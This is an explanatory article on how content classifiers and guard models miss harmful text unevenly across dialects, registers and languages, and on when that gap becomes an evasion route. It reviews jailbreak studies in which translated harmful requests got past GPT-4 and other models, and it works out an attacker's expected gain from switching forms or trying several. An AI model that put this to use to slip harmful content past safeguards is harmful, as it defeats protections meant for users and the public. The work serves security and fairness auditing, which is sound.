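# Evading content classifiers through their uneven accuracy across dialects, registers and topics

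## Content classifiers, their errors, and the groups compared

A content classifier is a model or a rule that gives a text a score for harm and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Social media companies run classifiers on posts and comments, and chatbot companies run them on users' prompts and the chatbot's answers. Every classifier makes mistakes, and its error rate can vary with dialect, register and topic. A classifier that catches most threats in standard written English may miss more of them in a regional dialect, in slang, or on a subject for which its makers had few examples. Fairness researchers study these differences to help the people whose speech the classifier handles badly. Security researchers study them because someone sending a harmful message can write it in a style the classifier is more likely to miss.

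The classifier converts the text into numbers, uses them to compute a score, usually between 0 and 1, and compares the score with a threshold that the operator has set. A comment that scores 0.62 is flagged if the threshold is 0.5 and passes if it is 0.7. The operator decides what happens to flagged text, and may delete it, hide it, send it to a human reviewer, or have the chatbot refuse to respond.

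Whether a classifier has made an error depends on the written policy that defines what counts as harmful. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tested language models under several such criteria. Under its "appearance criterion", a text is unsafe if sensitive expressions in it are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant, and safe if it only mentions them in passing. Under another criterion, certain requests that mention harmful procedures should pass. Some models blocked these requests, which the paper counts as errors, though it acknowledges that many real platforms would want them blocked.

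### Kinds of classifier

The simplest classifier is a keyword list, which flags any text containing a forbidden word. It is fast, and anyone can see why it flagged something, but it misses text whose harm lies in its meaning rather than in particular words. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gives an example from a public test set, a sentence that demands that public schools shut out disabled children but contains no slurs or profanity.

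A trained toxicity classifier learns from many texts that people have labelled as toxic or not. It can recognise combinations of words that no word list would include, but it also learns its labellers' habits. The best-known such classifier is Perspective, from Google's unit Jigsaw. Perspective is also a moderation service, meaning that customers send text over the internet and receive scores without seeing the model. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) examined four such closed services, from OpenAI, Jigsaw, Google Cloud and Clarifai. Platforms use these services on users' comments, and OpenAI also requires developers to screen their data with its moderation service before they fine-tune (further train) its GPT models.

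Guard models are classifiers that developers build on a language model and place before or after another model to screen its prompts and answers. Examples include Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard. A guard model typically outputs a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it assigns to that word can serve as the score. The last kind of classifier is a general language model used as a judge, with no special training. The operator gives it the policy and the text and asks for a verdict. The policy is easy to change because it is only a paragraph of instructions, but the verdict also depends on how the operator writes them. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the instructions, the balance between the two kinds of error reversed in four of twelve tests, all with the same two models.

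In 2026 the industry is moving from the older kinds of classifier to the last two. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and cites lower demand for a standalone tool. On the support forum of Discourse, a discussion-board program, a contributor to the thread *Discourse Google Perspective API* wrote that customers already use a language-model feature instead of Perspective. This is one anecdote, but it fits Jigsaw's explanation. The closure also affects research. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) write in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Perspective had become the "de facto standard" for measuring toxicity automatically. Once it shuts down, nobody can repeat the published measurements of it on the original system.

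Developers can now screen messages to a language model with either a specialised classifier (a guard) or a general model used as a judge. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers. On ordinary content moderation, the best of each kind detected harm about equally well, and the typical specialised system was around five times faster. That speed is a good reason for a company that screens every message to keep a small dedicated classifier even where a larger model is available.

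### Counting the errors

A classifier can err by passing a harmful text or by flagging a harmless one. The miss rate, also called the false-negative rate, is the share of harmful texts that it passes. The detection rate is one minus the miss rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags.

In an invented example, a platform tests a classifier at three thresholds on 1,000 comments, 100 of them harmful and 900 harmless.

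| Threshold | Harmful texts flagged (of 100) | Harmless texts flagged (of 900) | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92 | 180 | 8% | 20% | 81.2% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 45 | 20% | 5% | 93.5% |
| 0.7 | 60 | 9 | 40% | 1% | 95.1% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags 80 of the 100 harmful comments, a detection rate of 80% and a miss rate of 20%. It also flags 45 of the 900 harmless comments, a false-positive rate of 5%. It classifies 80 + 855 = 935 of the 1,000 comments correctly, an accuracy of 93.5%.

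Raising the threshold to 0.7 flags 36 fewer harmless comments but lets 20 more harmful ones through. Lowering it to 0.3 catches more harmful comments but also flags more harmless ones. The operator can make either change without altering the classifier. Accuracy is a poor guide to choosing the threshold. In the table, accuracy is highest at 0.7, even though the classifier misses 40% of harmful comments there. Harmless comments outnumber harmful ones nine to one, so accuracy mostly reflects how many harmless comments are classified correctly.

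The AUC ("area under the curve") does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. A classifier that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every harmful text above every harmless text has an AUC of 1. The three thresholds in the table divide the scores into four bands. Comparing all 90,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless comment, with half a point for pairs in the same band, gives an AUC of about 0.93. This looks excellent, but a classifier with this AUC can miss 8% or 40% of harmful comments, depending on the threshold.

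Where to put the threshold depends on how common harm is and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Hu writes the expected cost as

R = (1 − π) × FPR + π × λ × Miss,

where π is the share of texts that are harmful, FPR the false-positive rate, and λ the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. Hu uses the formula to choose between models, but it works for thresholds too. With the invented table, π is 0.1. If the two errors cost the same (λ = 1), the threshold of 0.7 is cheapest, at 0.049. If a miss costs ten times as much, 0.5 is cheapest, and if it costs twenty times as much, 0.3 is. So two careful operators can run the same classifier at quite different miss rates, and neither need be making a mistake.

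Operators can't always trade false positives against misses by adjusting a classifier's threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a fast guard that checks a chatbot's answer sentence by sentence. At a threshold of 0.5, it cut off 95.0% of harmful answers and 28.5% of harmless ones. An operator can raise the threshold to cut off fewer harmless answers, but the guard will then miss more harmful ones. Another guard tested in the paper writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and its scores clustered so tightly at the two extremes that they left no usable range of thresholds for holding false positives to a strict limit.

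Classifiers with similar overall accuracy can make very different errors. Hu tested language models on the same 1,400 or so texts, about half of them harmful. GPT-4.1 mini was right 84.7% of the time and Gemma 2 9B 82.7%. But GPT-4.1 mini missed 24.9% of the harmful texts and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Gemma 2 9B missed only 7.5% and flagged 27.2%. Other models made even more errors of one kind, with Llama 3.1 8B flagging 85% of harmless texts and OLMo 2 7B missing 54% of harmful ones.

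A classifier's measured accuracy depends as much on the mix of texts as on the model. Test sets split evenly between harmful and harmless texts are convenient, but real traffic is mostly harmless. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human annotators flagged 2.4% of a random sample of posts, while several models flagged between 20% and 55% of the same sample. Gemini 3.5 was the exception, flagging less than 6%. If the annotators were correct, a model that flagged 28.1% of the posts was right in at most about one flag in twelve, and a classifier that flagged nothing would have been 97.6% accurate.

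Miss rates also vary between test sets. Waibl and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard, the best performer on harmful prompts, missed 5.1% of them, with a false-positive rate that rounds to zero. Hu found that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful texts and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Part of the difference surely comes from the models. But Waibl and colleagues kept only clearly harmful or clearly harmless prompts, whereas Hu's collection includes implied insults and prompts that people wrote to get past safeguards. ShieldGemma's policy also covers only four types of harm. A miss rate depends on the classifier, the threshold and the texts, so a published figure is of little use without all three.

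### The groups compared

The miss rate can vary within a test set as well as between test sets. A subgroup is a set of texts that share some feature, and the gap is the difference in an error rate between two subgroups, or between the subgroups with the lowest and highest rates. Four features recur in the research, and they are easy to confuse.

A dialect is a variety of a language tied to a region or community, with its own grammar and vocabulary. "The car needs washed" is ordinary English in Scotland and parts of the American Midwest, while people elsewhere would write "needs to be washed". Register is the way of writing that suits a situation. The same person might write "Kindly return the form by Friday" to a client and "get that form back to me by fri" to a friend. Dialect generally depends on the writer and register on the occasion, but the two overlap because some communities use their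 dialect mainly in casual settings.

A harm category is the kind of harm that a policy names, such as hate, fraud, weapons or self-harm. Harmless texts can share its subject. For example, a bank's notice warning customers about fake invoices is about fraud. The targeted group is the group that a text attacks or, if the text is harmless, mentions. "My neighbour is deaf and teaches chess" mentions deaf people. The targeted group is separate from the dialect, because someone outside a group can write about it. A classifier could be good at detecting insults against a group and still misjudge that group's own way of writing, as with the over-flagging of African American English.

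A writer can change a message's dialect or register and keep its meaning, but changing its harm category or target changes what the message is about, so it may no longer serve a writer with a fixed purpose.

Operators usually apply one threshold to every subgroup, but a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing in each. A classifier is well calibrated across subgroups if a given score means the same thing in all of them. Otherwise, moving the threshold changes the gap between subgroups as well as the average. Achara and Chhabra compared four services at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 and found that the change could make the treatment of different groups more or less equal. Most overall evaluations do not measure this. Hu, for instance, notes that *Safety-Flag* reports no results by dialect or group.

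### Evasion attacks

An evasion attack changes an input at the time of use so that it passes the classifier, and leaves the classifier unchanged. The standard vocabulary comes from research on spam and malware filters, in two papers from 2013 and 2014 that were reposted in 2017. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) describes an attacker who starts with an input they want to get through and seeks an altered version with a low enough score, under a limit on how much the input may change. Without that limit, the attacker could replace a spam message with a harmless one, which would pass the filter but no longer be spam. For a spam filter, the paper suggests capping the number of words the attacker may change, so that the message keeps its meaning. Such a cap fits dialect and register poorly, because rewriting a formal sentence in a casual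 register can change nearly every word without changing the meaning.

The companion paper, *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017), separates attacks that interfere with a classifier's training from attacks that only exploit the existing classifier. Evasion is the second kind. The paper also explains that ordinary testing reveals little about evasion because it assumes that the texts the classifier will process in use resemble those in the test. An opponent who adapts deliberately breaks that assumption.

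*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, classifies evasion as a violation of a system's integrity. It does not cover errors that occur without an adversary. A high miss rate in one dialect is an error of this kind when people write in the dialect because it is their own. It becomes a security problem when someone adopts the dialect to exploit the miss rate, even though the classifier receives the same sort of text in both cases.

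At the threshold of 0.5, the invented platform's classifier missed 20 of 100 harmful comments. Suppose that 80 of those comments were in a formal register and 20 in a casual one, and that the classifier missed 8 of the formal comments and 12 of the casual ones. The average miss rate is 20%, but the rate is 10% for formal comments and 60% for casual ones, a gap of 50 percentage points. A defender who relies on the average would not see this gap, and someone who is free to choose the form of a message could exploit it by writing casually.

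## How an uneven miss rate becomes an evasion route

The invented platform's classifier missed 60% of harmful comments in a casual register and 10% of those in a formal one. A formal threat rewritten casually may not have a 60% chance of passing, because different people wrote the casual comments, perhaps on other subjects, and some of those comments may have been hard to catch for reasons unrelated to register. The effect of switching registers has to be measured separately.

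### Gaps between subgroups and gains from switching

Take two subgroups, A and B, and let m(A) and m(B) be the classifier's miss rates on the harmful texts that people ordinarily write in each. The gap on ordinary text, which fairness audits measure, is

m(B) − m(A).

Now suppose that someone alters texts from both subgroups by the same method and under the same limit, such as a cap on the number of changed letters, and that every text stays in its own subgroup. If the adversarial miss rates are a(A) and a(B), the gap under attack is

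a(B) − a(A).

Najjar, Ronen and Sharif (2025), in *Sy-FAR*, studied gaps of this kind in face recognition, where a person wearing specially made glasses can cause the system to misidentify them. They illustrate the problem with two models that both classify 60% of attacked images correctly. That overall figure hides the fact that one model's rate is 40 percentage points lower for one person than for another. Robustness bias, a difference in how large an alteration the classifier withstands, is a closely related measure. The gap shows who is poorly protected, but because people can't choose their faces, it doesn't show what anyone could gain by changing subgroup.

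A writer can choose a register, and the gain from moving a text out of A and into B is

m(A→B) − m(A),

where m(A→B) is the miss rate on texts from A that someone has rewritten in the form of B. Adding and subtracting m(B) splits the gain into two parts:

m(A→B) − m(A) = [m(B) − m(A)] + [m(A→B) − m(B)].

The first bracket is the gap on ordinary text, and the second is the difference between rewritten texts and native ones. If the classifier misses 10% of formal comments, 60% of native casual comments and 25% of formal comments rewritten as casual, the gap is 50 points but the gain from rewriting is only 15. The second bracket can also cancel the gap entirely. A large gap is therefore a reason to suspect an evasion route, but only a test on rewritten texts can confirm it.

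### The average miss rate and the largest one

Suppose for now that rewritten texts do behave like native ones. Let p be the share of all harmful texts that fall in a subgroup and m the miss rate there. The average miss rate that an operator reports is

M = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ.

Someone who knows the miss rates and can write in any of the subgroups picks the subgroup with the largest m. The shares p drop out because it makes no difference to this writer how many other people use the form. Since M is a weighted average of the miss rates, the largest m is always at least M, and the two are equal only when every subgroup with a nonzero share has the same miss rate.

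| Subgroup | Share of harmful texts | Miss rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 4.5 points |
| 2 | 8% | 12% | 0.96 points |
| 3 | 2% | 40% | 0.8 points |
| All | 100% | | 6.3% |

In this example the operator reports a miss rate of 6.3%, but a writer who moves to the third subgroup has a 40% chance of passing. That subgroup is so rare that it adds less than one percentage point to the average.

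An operator who judges the classifier by its average miss rate would fix the first subgroup rather than the third, where the miss rate is highest. Halving the first subgroup's miss rate lowers the average from 6.3% to 4.0% but leaves the largest rate at 40%. Halving the third subgroup's rate cuts the largest rate to 20% but lowers the average only to 5.9%.

An attack can change the mix of inputs, so Biggio and colleagues recommend that designers state in advance how it would do so and then test the classifier on the new mix. If a fifth of harmful texts came from the third subgroup instead of a fiftieth, and the first subgroup's share fell by the same amount, the average miss rate would double to 12.6% with no change to the classifier.

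The table does not account for rewritten texts that no longer serve their purpose. If only 70% still do, and they pass as often as the spoiled ones, the yield is 0.7 × 40% = 28%. Spoiled texts may well pass more often, since a garbled threat gives the classifier less to detect. In the worst case for the writer, the spoiled 30% all pass, and the yield is only 10%. In the best case, none of them pass, and the yield is 40%. Even 10% is twice what the writer would get by staying in the first subgroup.

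The 40% in the table becomes a way past a real system only if four conditions hold. The classifier must miss rewritten texts about as often as native ones. The rewritten message must still do what its writer wants. The writer must find the weak subgroup before running out of tries. Any later checks must also miss the message.

### Whether rewritten text passes

Researchers have tested the first premise mostly by switching languages, which is a bigger change than switching dialect or register but is easy to study with machine translation. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful requests into twelve languages, sent them to the summer 2023 version of GPT-4, and labelled the answers by hand. GPT-4 complied with 0.96% of the requests in English. For low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, the paper gives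 a headline figure of 79.04%.

The 79% is not quite comparable to the English rate, because it counts a request as successful if it worked in any of four languages, which gives each request four tries instead of one. The highest rate for a single language was 53.08%, still more than fifty times the English rate.

For the other study from that autumn, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had native speakers translate 315 harmful prompts into nine languages. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 0.95% of the prompts in English, 3.60% in high-resource languages and 10.16% in low-resource ones. ChatGPT's rate was also about three times as high in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Deng and colleagues call this scenario unintentional because people who simply write in their own language would encounter the same behaviour.

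The researchers then added the same ready-made English jailbreak instruction to every prompt. With it, ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 72.06% for English prompts and averaged 80.92% for the other nine languages, a difference of 8.9 points. Without it, the rates had been 0.63% and 10.19%, a difference of 9.6 points. The instruction therefore changed the difference little, but it reduced the ratio of the non-English rate to the English rate from about 16 to 1.1. How much language matters under attack depends on which of these two measures is used.

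In later models, the size of this effect has changed, and in some cases so has its direction. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, sent fewer than fifty of Deng and colleagues' prompts, in English and four African languages, to seven commercial models from 2024 and early 2025. Only one model gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the prompts in any language. English still had the lowest rate of harmful answers on every model, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few prompts.

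Marx and Dunaiski overstate the improvement by contrasting their low rates with a rate of 83.49% that they attribute to the 2023 study. In that study, plain translation into low-resource languages produced unsafe answers from ChatGPT 14.92% of the time on average. A rate above 80% fits only the runs that added a jailbreak instruction. The rate for translation alone did fall, but by much less.

Other recent tests found some models more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran the full set of Deng and colleagues' prompts on 61 model configurations, ten times per prompt, and found this pattern in 22 configurations. The Grok models, for example, gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in their safest language. The 22 configurations include some that share a base model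 and differ only in sampling settings, and 16 belong to the Grok family. But the pattern also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on a second set of prompts, this time including some GPT models.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, found both directions among eight openly available models. They took 200 harmful requests, replaced the harmful phrases with placeholders, translated the remaining text into up to 60 languages, and then refilled the placeholders.

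| Model | Unsafe answers, original English | Unsafe answers, translated (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% |

Anyone testing Olmo only in English would have thought it perfectly safe on these requests. Translation made Llama safer. Gemma's result depended on the prompts, and on a second set its unsafe rate rose from 0.8% to 3.2% after translation. GPT-OSS achieved its low rates partly by refusing many requests, including 31.8% of the harmless ones built from the same templates. The right-hand column is an average, so it can hide a high rate in a single language. A mean of 0.4% over 60 languages could include one with a rate above 20%.

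How much an attacker gains by switching languages can depend on what else is in the text. For *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), professional translators put 1,235 national-security prompts into Korean, most of them using jailbreak tactics such as role-play. Across the models tested, the Korean versions drew less harmful content than the English ones. When the researchers removed the tactics, this gap shrank for closed models and reversed for open ones. Part of the models' apparent caution in Korean probably came from the tactics working less well outside the language they were written for.

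The evidence so far concerns chatbots' own refusals, and a separate content classifier could behave differently. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) distinguishes what a model will generate from what a moderation system will flag, although both depend on recognising harm in the language of the input. Fewer studies test classifiers with a paired design, in which the content stays the same and only the form changes. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) used this design with requests for articles promoting false claims, about 84,000 in each of eight languages. Llama Guard 3 flagged 42.6% of the requests in English and between 9.1% and 50.3% in the other languages, so moving a request out of English could raise its chance of passing by up to 33 points or lower it by up to 8.

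Khan and colleagues count every unflagged request as a failure, which is harsh because many of the false claims fall outside the kinds of harm listed in Llama Guard's policy. But this objection applies equally in all eight languages, so it cannot explain the differences between them. A small gap between languages can also be misleading. In their results, the first Llama Guard flagged 4.2% of the English requests and between 0.2% and 5.5% of those in the other languages. The gap was only a few points because the classifier caught almost nothing in any language.

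Developers have met the same problem. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), in which developers describe their multilingual guard model, states that early tests missed translated harmful prompts at a rate well above the English one, but gives no figures. After an early version was trained on translations of harmful texts only, it began flagging harmless sentences in non-Latin scripts, so switching to such a script would have made a message more likely to be flagged.

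The cleanest paired test comes from *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026). It covered 19 guards that check each action of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with tools, before the action takes effect. Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated only the user's request, into five languages, and kept the agent's history and proposed action identical to the last byte, so the harmful content did not change. Results for guards built on the strongest commercial models shifted by about one percentage point at most. Every significant loss of detection occurred in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the largest was 7.4 points. Guards of 12 to 30 billion parameters mostly blocked more harmless actions instead.

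A few requests accounted for most of the changed verdicts. Translating one of them raised the share of associated actions that one guard blocked from 12% to 92%. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also reworded the requests in English, using casual, terse and elaborately polite styles, among others. Among the guards whose verdicts changed at all, rewording had a smaller effect than translation. Results on language switching therefore can't simply be applied to register.

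The first premise could fail if classifiers miss a subgroup's native texts for reasons that rewriting does not reproduce. Paired designs test this by comparing each text with its rewritten version. Rewriting helps texts evade some classifiers, but with others it makes no difference or makes the texts easier to catch. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on the classifier and the switch. It cannot be inferred from the size of the gap on ordinary text or the rarity of the language.

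### Whether the message survives

A message that gets past a classifier is useful to its writer only if it can still be understood. This was a severe constraint in the 2023 GPT-4 study by Yong and colleagues, who labelled answers "unclear" if they neither helped nor refused. Unclear answers made up between 12% and 67% of the total in each of the four low-resource languages, compared with none in English. In some of them, GPT-4 had misinterpreted the request, for instance by taking a computer script for the script of a play. The two languages with the most unclear answers also had the fewest successful ones.

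A model can also look safe because it doesn't understand what it is asked. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports fewer harmful answers in several low-resource languages, but no increase in refusals. The models had often failed to understand the question, which the paper calls "robustness-by-failure". This protection would disappear as the model got better at the language.

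Marx and Dunaiski similarly found that, in longer conversations, harmful answers became more common as translation quality improved, with correlations of about 0.9. The languages with the worst translations had the most nonsensical answers.

The loss seems modest on newer models and with careful translation. Zhang and colleagues found that only 2.2% of the Grok models' safer answers outside English were failures to understand, and correcting for them changed the results by less than a point. Neuwinger and colleagues had safety experts judge a sample of the prompts in eleven of the study's languages. The experts agreed with 91% of the harmful labels, so most of the translated prompts were still requests for the same thing as the English ones. In the invented example, a 91% survival rate would raise the yield from 28% to 36%.

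These figures concern messages to a chatbot, which may know dozens of languages and whose answer the user can translate back. A threat or a fraudulent offer has to reach a person, and it won't frighten or deceive someone who can't read it. For messages between people, switching language is therefore often useless, while switching to a casual register may not weaken the message at all. The language studies overstate the danger for a comment section in this respect, but they may understate the danger from changes of register that leave the message fully intelligible. Those changes need to be studied separately.

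### Whether the writer can find the weak subgroup

In the example, only a writer who knows which subgroup has the highest miss rate can reliably exploit it. A writer who picks one of the three subgroups at random and has a single try passes 19% of the time, the unweighted mean of 5%, 12% and 40%. That is three times the reported average and just under half the maximum.

With one try in each subgroup, the result depends on how the misses overlap. If they are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is

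1 − (0.95 × 0.88 × 0.60) = 49.8%.

If every message missed in a stronger subgroup is also missed in the weaker ones, the extra tries add nothing and the chance stays at 40%. At the other extreme, if no message passes in more than one form, the chance rises to 57%, the sum of the three rates.

The 2023 studies can be used to check which of these is realistic, because both report a combined rate and rates for single languages.

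| Test on GPT-4 | Highest single language | Observed for any language | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues, four low-resource languages | 53.1% | 79.0% | 84.0% |
| Yong and colleagues, four mid-resource languages | 13.3% | 21.9% | 29.5% |

Extra tries helped in every case, but less than they would have if the misses were independent. For the low-resource languages, the observed rates were close to the independent case. Deng and colleagues report a combined rate of 27.3% for GPT-4 across nine languages whose individual rates averaged 5.96%. Independent misses would have produced at least 42%, so in their data the same prompts tended to succeed in several languages.

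Someone probing a closed service blindly may be stopped before finding a weakness, because failed attempts leave records and the service can suspend an account after a few flagged messages. Experience with one system is also a poor guide to another, since many models turned out to be weaker in English than in the languages that looked weak in 2023. These obstacles matter much less to someone who can download the classifier, because the operator can't count attempts made on another person's computer. Biggio and colleagues advise designers to assume that only a realistic minimum about the system will stay secret, and it is hard to hide which subgroup a classifier handles poorly once ordinary users have started complaining.

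Zhang and colleagues gave models the same prompt ten times and found that the models' answers were less consistent in low-resource languages. Testing each prompt only once will therefore give a wrong estimate of what happens over several attempts, especially in these languages, which are already tested least.

### Whether a later check catches the message

Most services do not rely on one classifier. A chatbot may refuse a request that its input guard has passed, and a platform may have human reviewers and a button for reporting abuse. The chance of getting past two checks is the first check's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the texts the first one missed. If the second check misses 20% of those, the 40% in the example falls to 8%.

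That is a large improvement, but the second check would also reduce the 5% in the first subgroup to 1%, so an attacker would still be eight times as likely to get through in the third subgroup. A second layer removes this advantage only if it is strong where the first is weak. If both learned from the same mostly English examples, they may share the weakness. If the second check missed 80% of what the first one missed in the third subgroup, the pass rate there would be 32%.

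Khan and colleagues tested chatbots and guards on the same false claims, so their results allow a rough comparison of the two layers. GPT-4o wrote the articles less often than in most other languages when the request was in the language Llama Guard 3 flagged least, and almost always wrote them in the language the guard flagged most. A system that combined the two would therefore have been more even across languages than the guard alone, apparently by luck. The comparison covers one guard, one chatbot and one kind of harm, so it shows that layers can compensate for each other but gives no reason to expect that they generally will.

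### Use outside the laboratory

People adapt harmful messages to get past classifiers. Biggio and colleagues cite spammers who misspell the words that filters look for, and both spam and filters have become more elaborate as each side adapts to the other. But misspelling changes words within a dialect, register or language, so it is not evidence that anyone has switched to a different one because the classifier was weaker there.

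The best-known failures of moderation in poorly served languages involve no switching. In two that Sabadin and colleagues discuss, the people most exposed were those whose languages the systems served least. An assessment that Facebook commissioned concluded in 2018 that the company had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that the moderation systems of Meta, Facebook's parent company, had failed to detect and respond properly to content targeting the Tigrayan community during the war in northern Ethiopia.

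The two cases show that harmful text can do serious damage where moderation is weak, but neither isolates the classifier gap as the cause. The people spreading the content already shared a language with their audience, so they didn't need to change it to exploit a weak classifier. This is the unintentional scenario of the 2023 language studies on a much larger scale. Other things also went wrong. In Ethiopia, according to Amnesty, Meta's algorithms amplified the content, and better detection alone might not have prevented its spread.

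To show that someone had used a gap to evade the classifier, an investigator would need to find the same actor sending much the same message in two forms, with the classifier blocking one and allowing the other. The investigator would also have to rule out differences in human review and in how the platform promoted the two versions. Platforms hold logs that could be used to check this. A rise in harmful posts in a subgroup where the classifier is weak would not be enough, since more people might have started writing in that form for unrelated reasons.

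## Telling a real gap from a statistical artefact

Researchers measure miss rates on a limited number of texts, so some of the difference between any two subgroups is luck. The invented platform's classifier missed 12 of 20 casual comments and 8 of 80 formal ones. The Wilson interval, a range of plausible true rates that works for small samples, is 39% to 78% for the casual comments and 5% to 19% for the formal ones. These ranges don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be luck, but its size is very uncertain. Most published gaps are smaller. Researchers also often compare ten or more languages and report only the two extremes, so luck accounts for much more of the reported gap.

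### Why equal service still produces a gap

Suppose a classifier misses exactly 10% of harmful texts in each of ten language varieties, and someone tests it on 100 harmful texts per variety. The measured rates will scatter around 10% with a standard deviation of

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 0.03,

or three percentage points. The best-minus-worst gap compares the luckiest result with the unluckiest. Among ten results that scatter like this, the two extremes lie about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average, which makes a gap of roughly 9 points where no true difference exists.

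Sabadin and colleagues simulated this situation 20,000 times for each combination of varieties and cases, always with a true error rate of 10%. The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

| Varieties compared | 50 cases each | 100 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
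| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Testing four times as many cases only halves the gap expected from chance, and adding varieties widens it. All three authors have ties to a company that makes moderation systems, but the simulation involves no product, and the formula above gives almost the same numbers.

Other measures of disparity have the same fault. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six of them, including the best-minus-worst gap, and found that all six exaggerate the differences between groups. For the variance of the groups' rates, they give the exact size of the error:

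expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance.

In the example above, the true variance is zero and the sampling variance is 3² = 9, so the measured variance will average 9 even though the classifier treats every variety alike. Auditors can correct for this by estimating the sampling variance and subtracting it, which lets them keep small groups in the analysis instead of dropping them for being noisy. But someone looking for an evasion route cares about the weakest subgroup, and one weak subgroup among forty may hardly affect the variance.

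### Why the usual interval fails

The bootstrap is the standard way to calculate an interval for a statistic whose uncertainty has no simple formula. The analyst resamples the test results with replacement, recalculates the gap, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the recalculated gaps forms the interval, which should contain the true gap in 95 studies out of 100.

The resampling interval is much less reliable for the gap between the best and worst varieties. When Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten varieties with a true gap of 10 points, the interval contained that value in only 64% to 76% of runs. When the true gap was zero, the interval never contained zero, because the maximum minus the minimum can't be negative and resampled results almost always differ a little.

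Lum and colleagues identified resampling as a further cause, because it adds nearly as much noise to the measured rates as they already contain from sampling. With a 10% rate and 100 texts, the standard deviation of a resampled rate is about 4.2 percentage points instead of 3. Their "double-corrected" estimator therefore subtracts both amounts of noise. In simulations with 100 equally sized groups whose true performance ranged from 10% to 90%, the plain bootstrap interval for the variance contained the true value 15% of the time. Subtracting the noise once raised this to 68%, and subtracting it twice raised it to 95%.

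The correction can turn an apparent disparity into an inconclusive result. Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and compared its detection rates across racial and age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated a definite disparity, while the corrected ones included zero. The oldest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people. A corrected interval that includes zero means that the data don't show whether the model treats everyone equally.

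### The permutation test

Sabadin and colleagues recommend comparing the measured gap with the gap that chance alone would produce in the same data. In an invented example, ten varieties have 100 harmful texts each, and the classifier misses 100 of the 1,000. It misses 5 in the variety it handles best and 16 in the one it handles worst, a gap of 11 percentage points. The test has four steps.

1. Pool the 1,000 results, which are 100 misses and 900 detections, and ignore which variety each came from.
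2. Shuffle them and deal them back into ten groups of 100. Any difference between these groups is luck.
3. Calculate the best-minus-worst gap for the shuffled groups.
4. Repeat the shuffle several thousand times.

If the classifier served all varieties equally well, we would expect a gap of about 9 points, the average across the shuffles. The measured gap of 11 points is only about 2 points larger. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap of at least 11 points. Here it is roughly a quarter, so the data give little reason to think that the classifier serves any variety worse. A measured gap of 20 points would be stronger evidence, since almost no shuffle would produce a gap that large.

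The shuffle assumes that results are independent, but in many test sets they are not. Test writers often use templates, sentence frames into which they insert the names of different groups. If a classifier handles a template badly, it may fail on every text made from that template. Shuffling the texts one by one would scatter these failures across the varieties and make the chance gap too small. The analyst should instead move all the texts from one template together, and do the same with texts by one author.

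Sabadin and colleagues used about 140 implicitly hateful texts per language, made from about 20 templates. Moving whole templates gave a chance gap about 1.7 times as large as independent texts would have. Since the chance gap shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 140 texts were equivalent to only about 50 independent ones. Writing more texts from the same templates would have added little.

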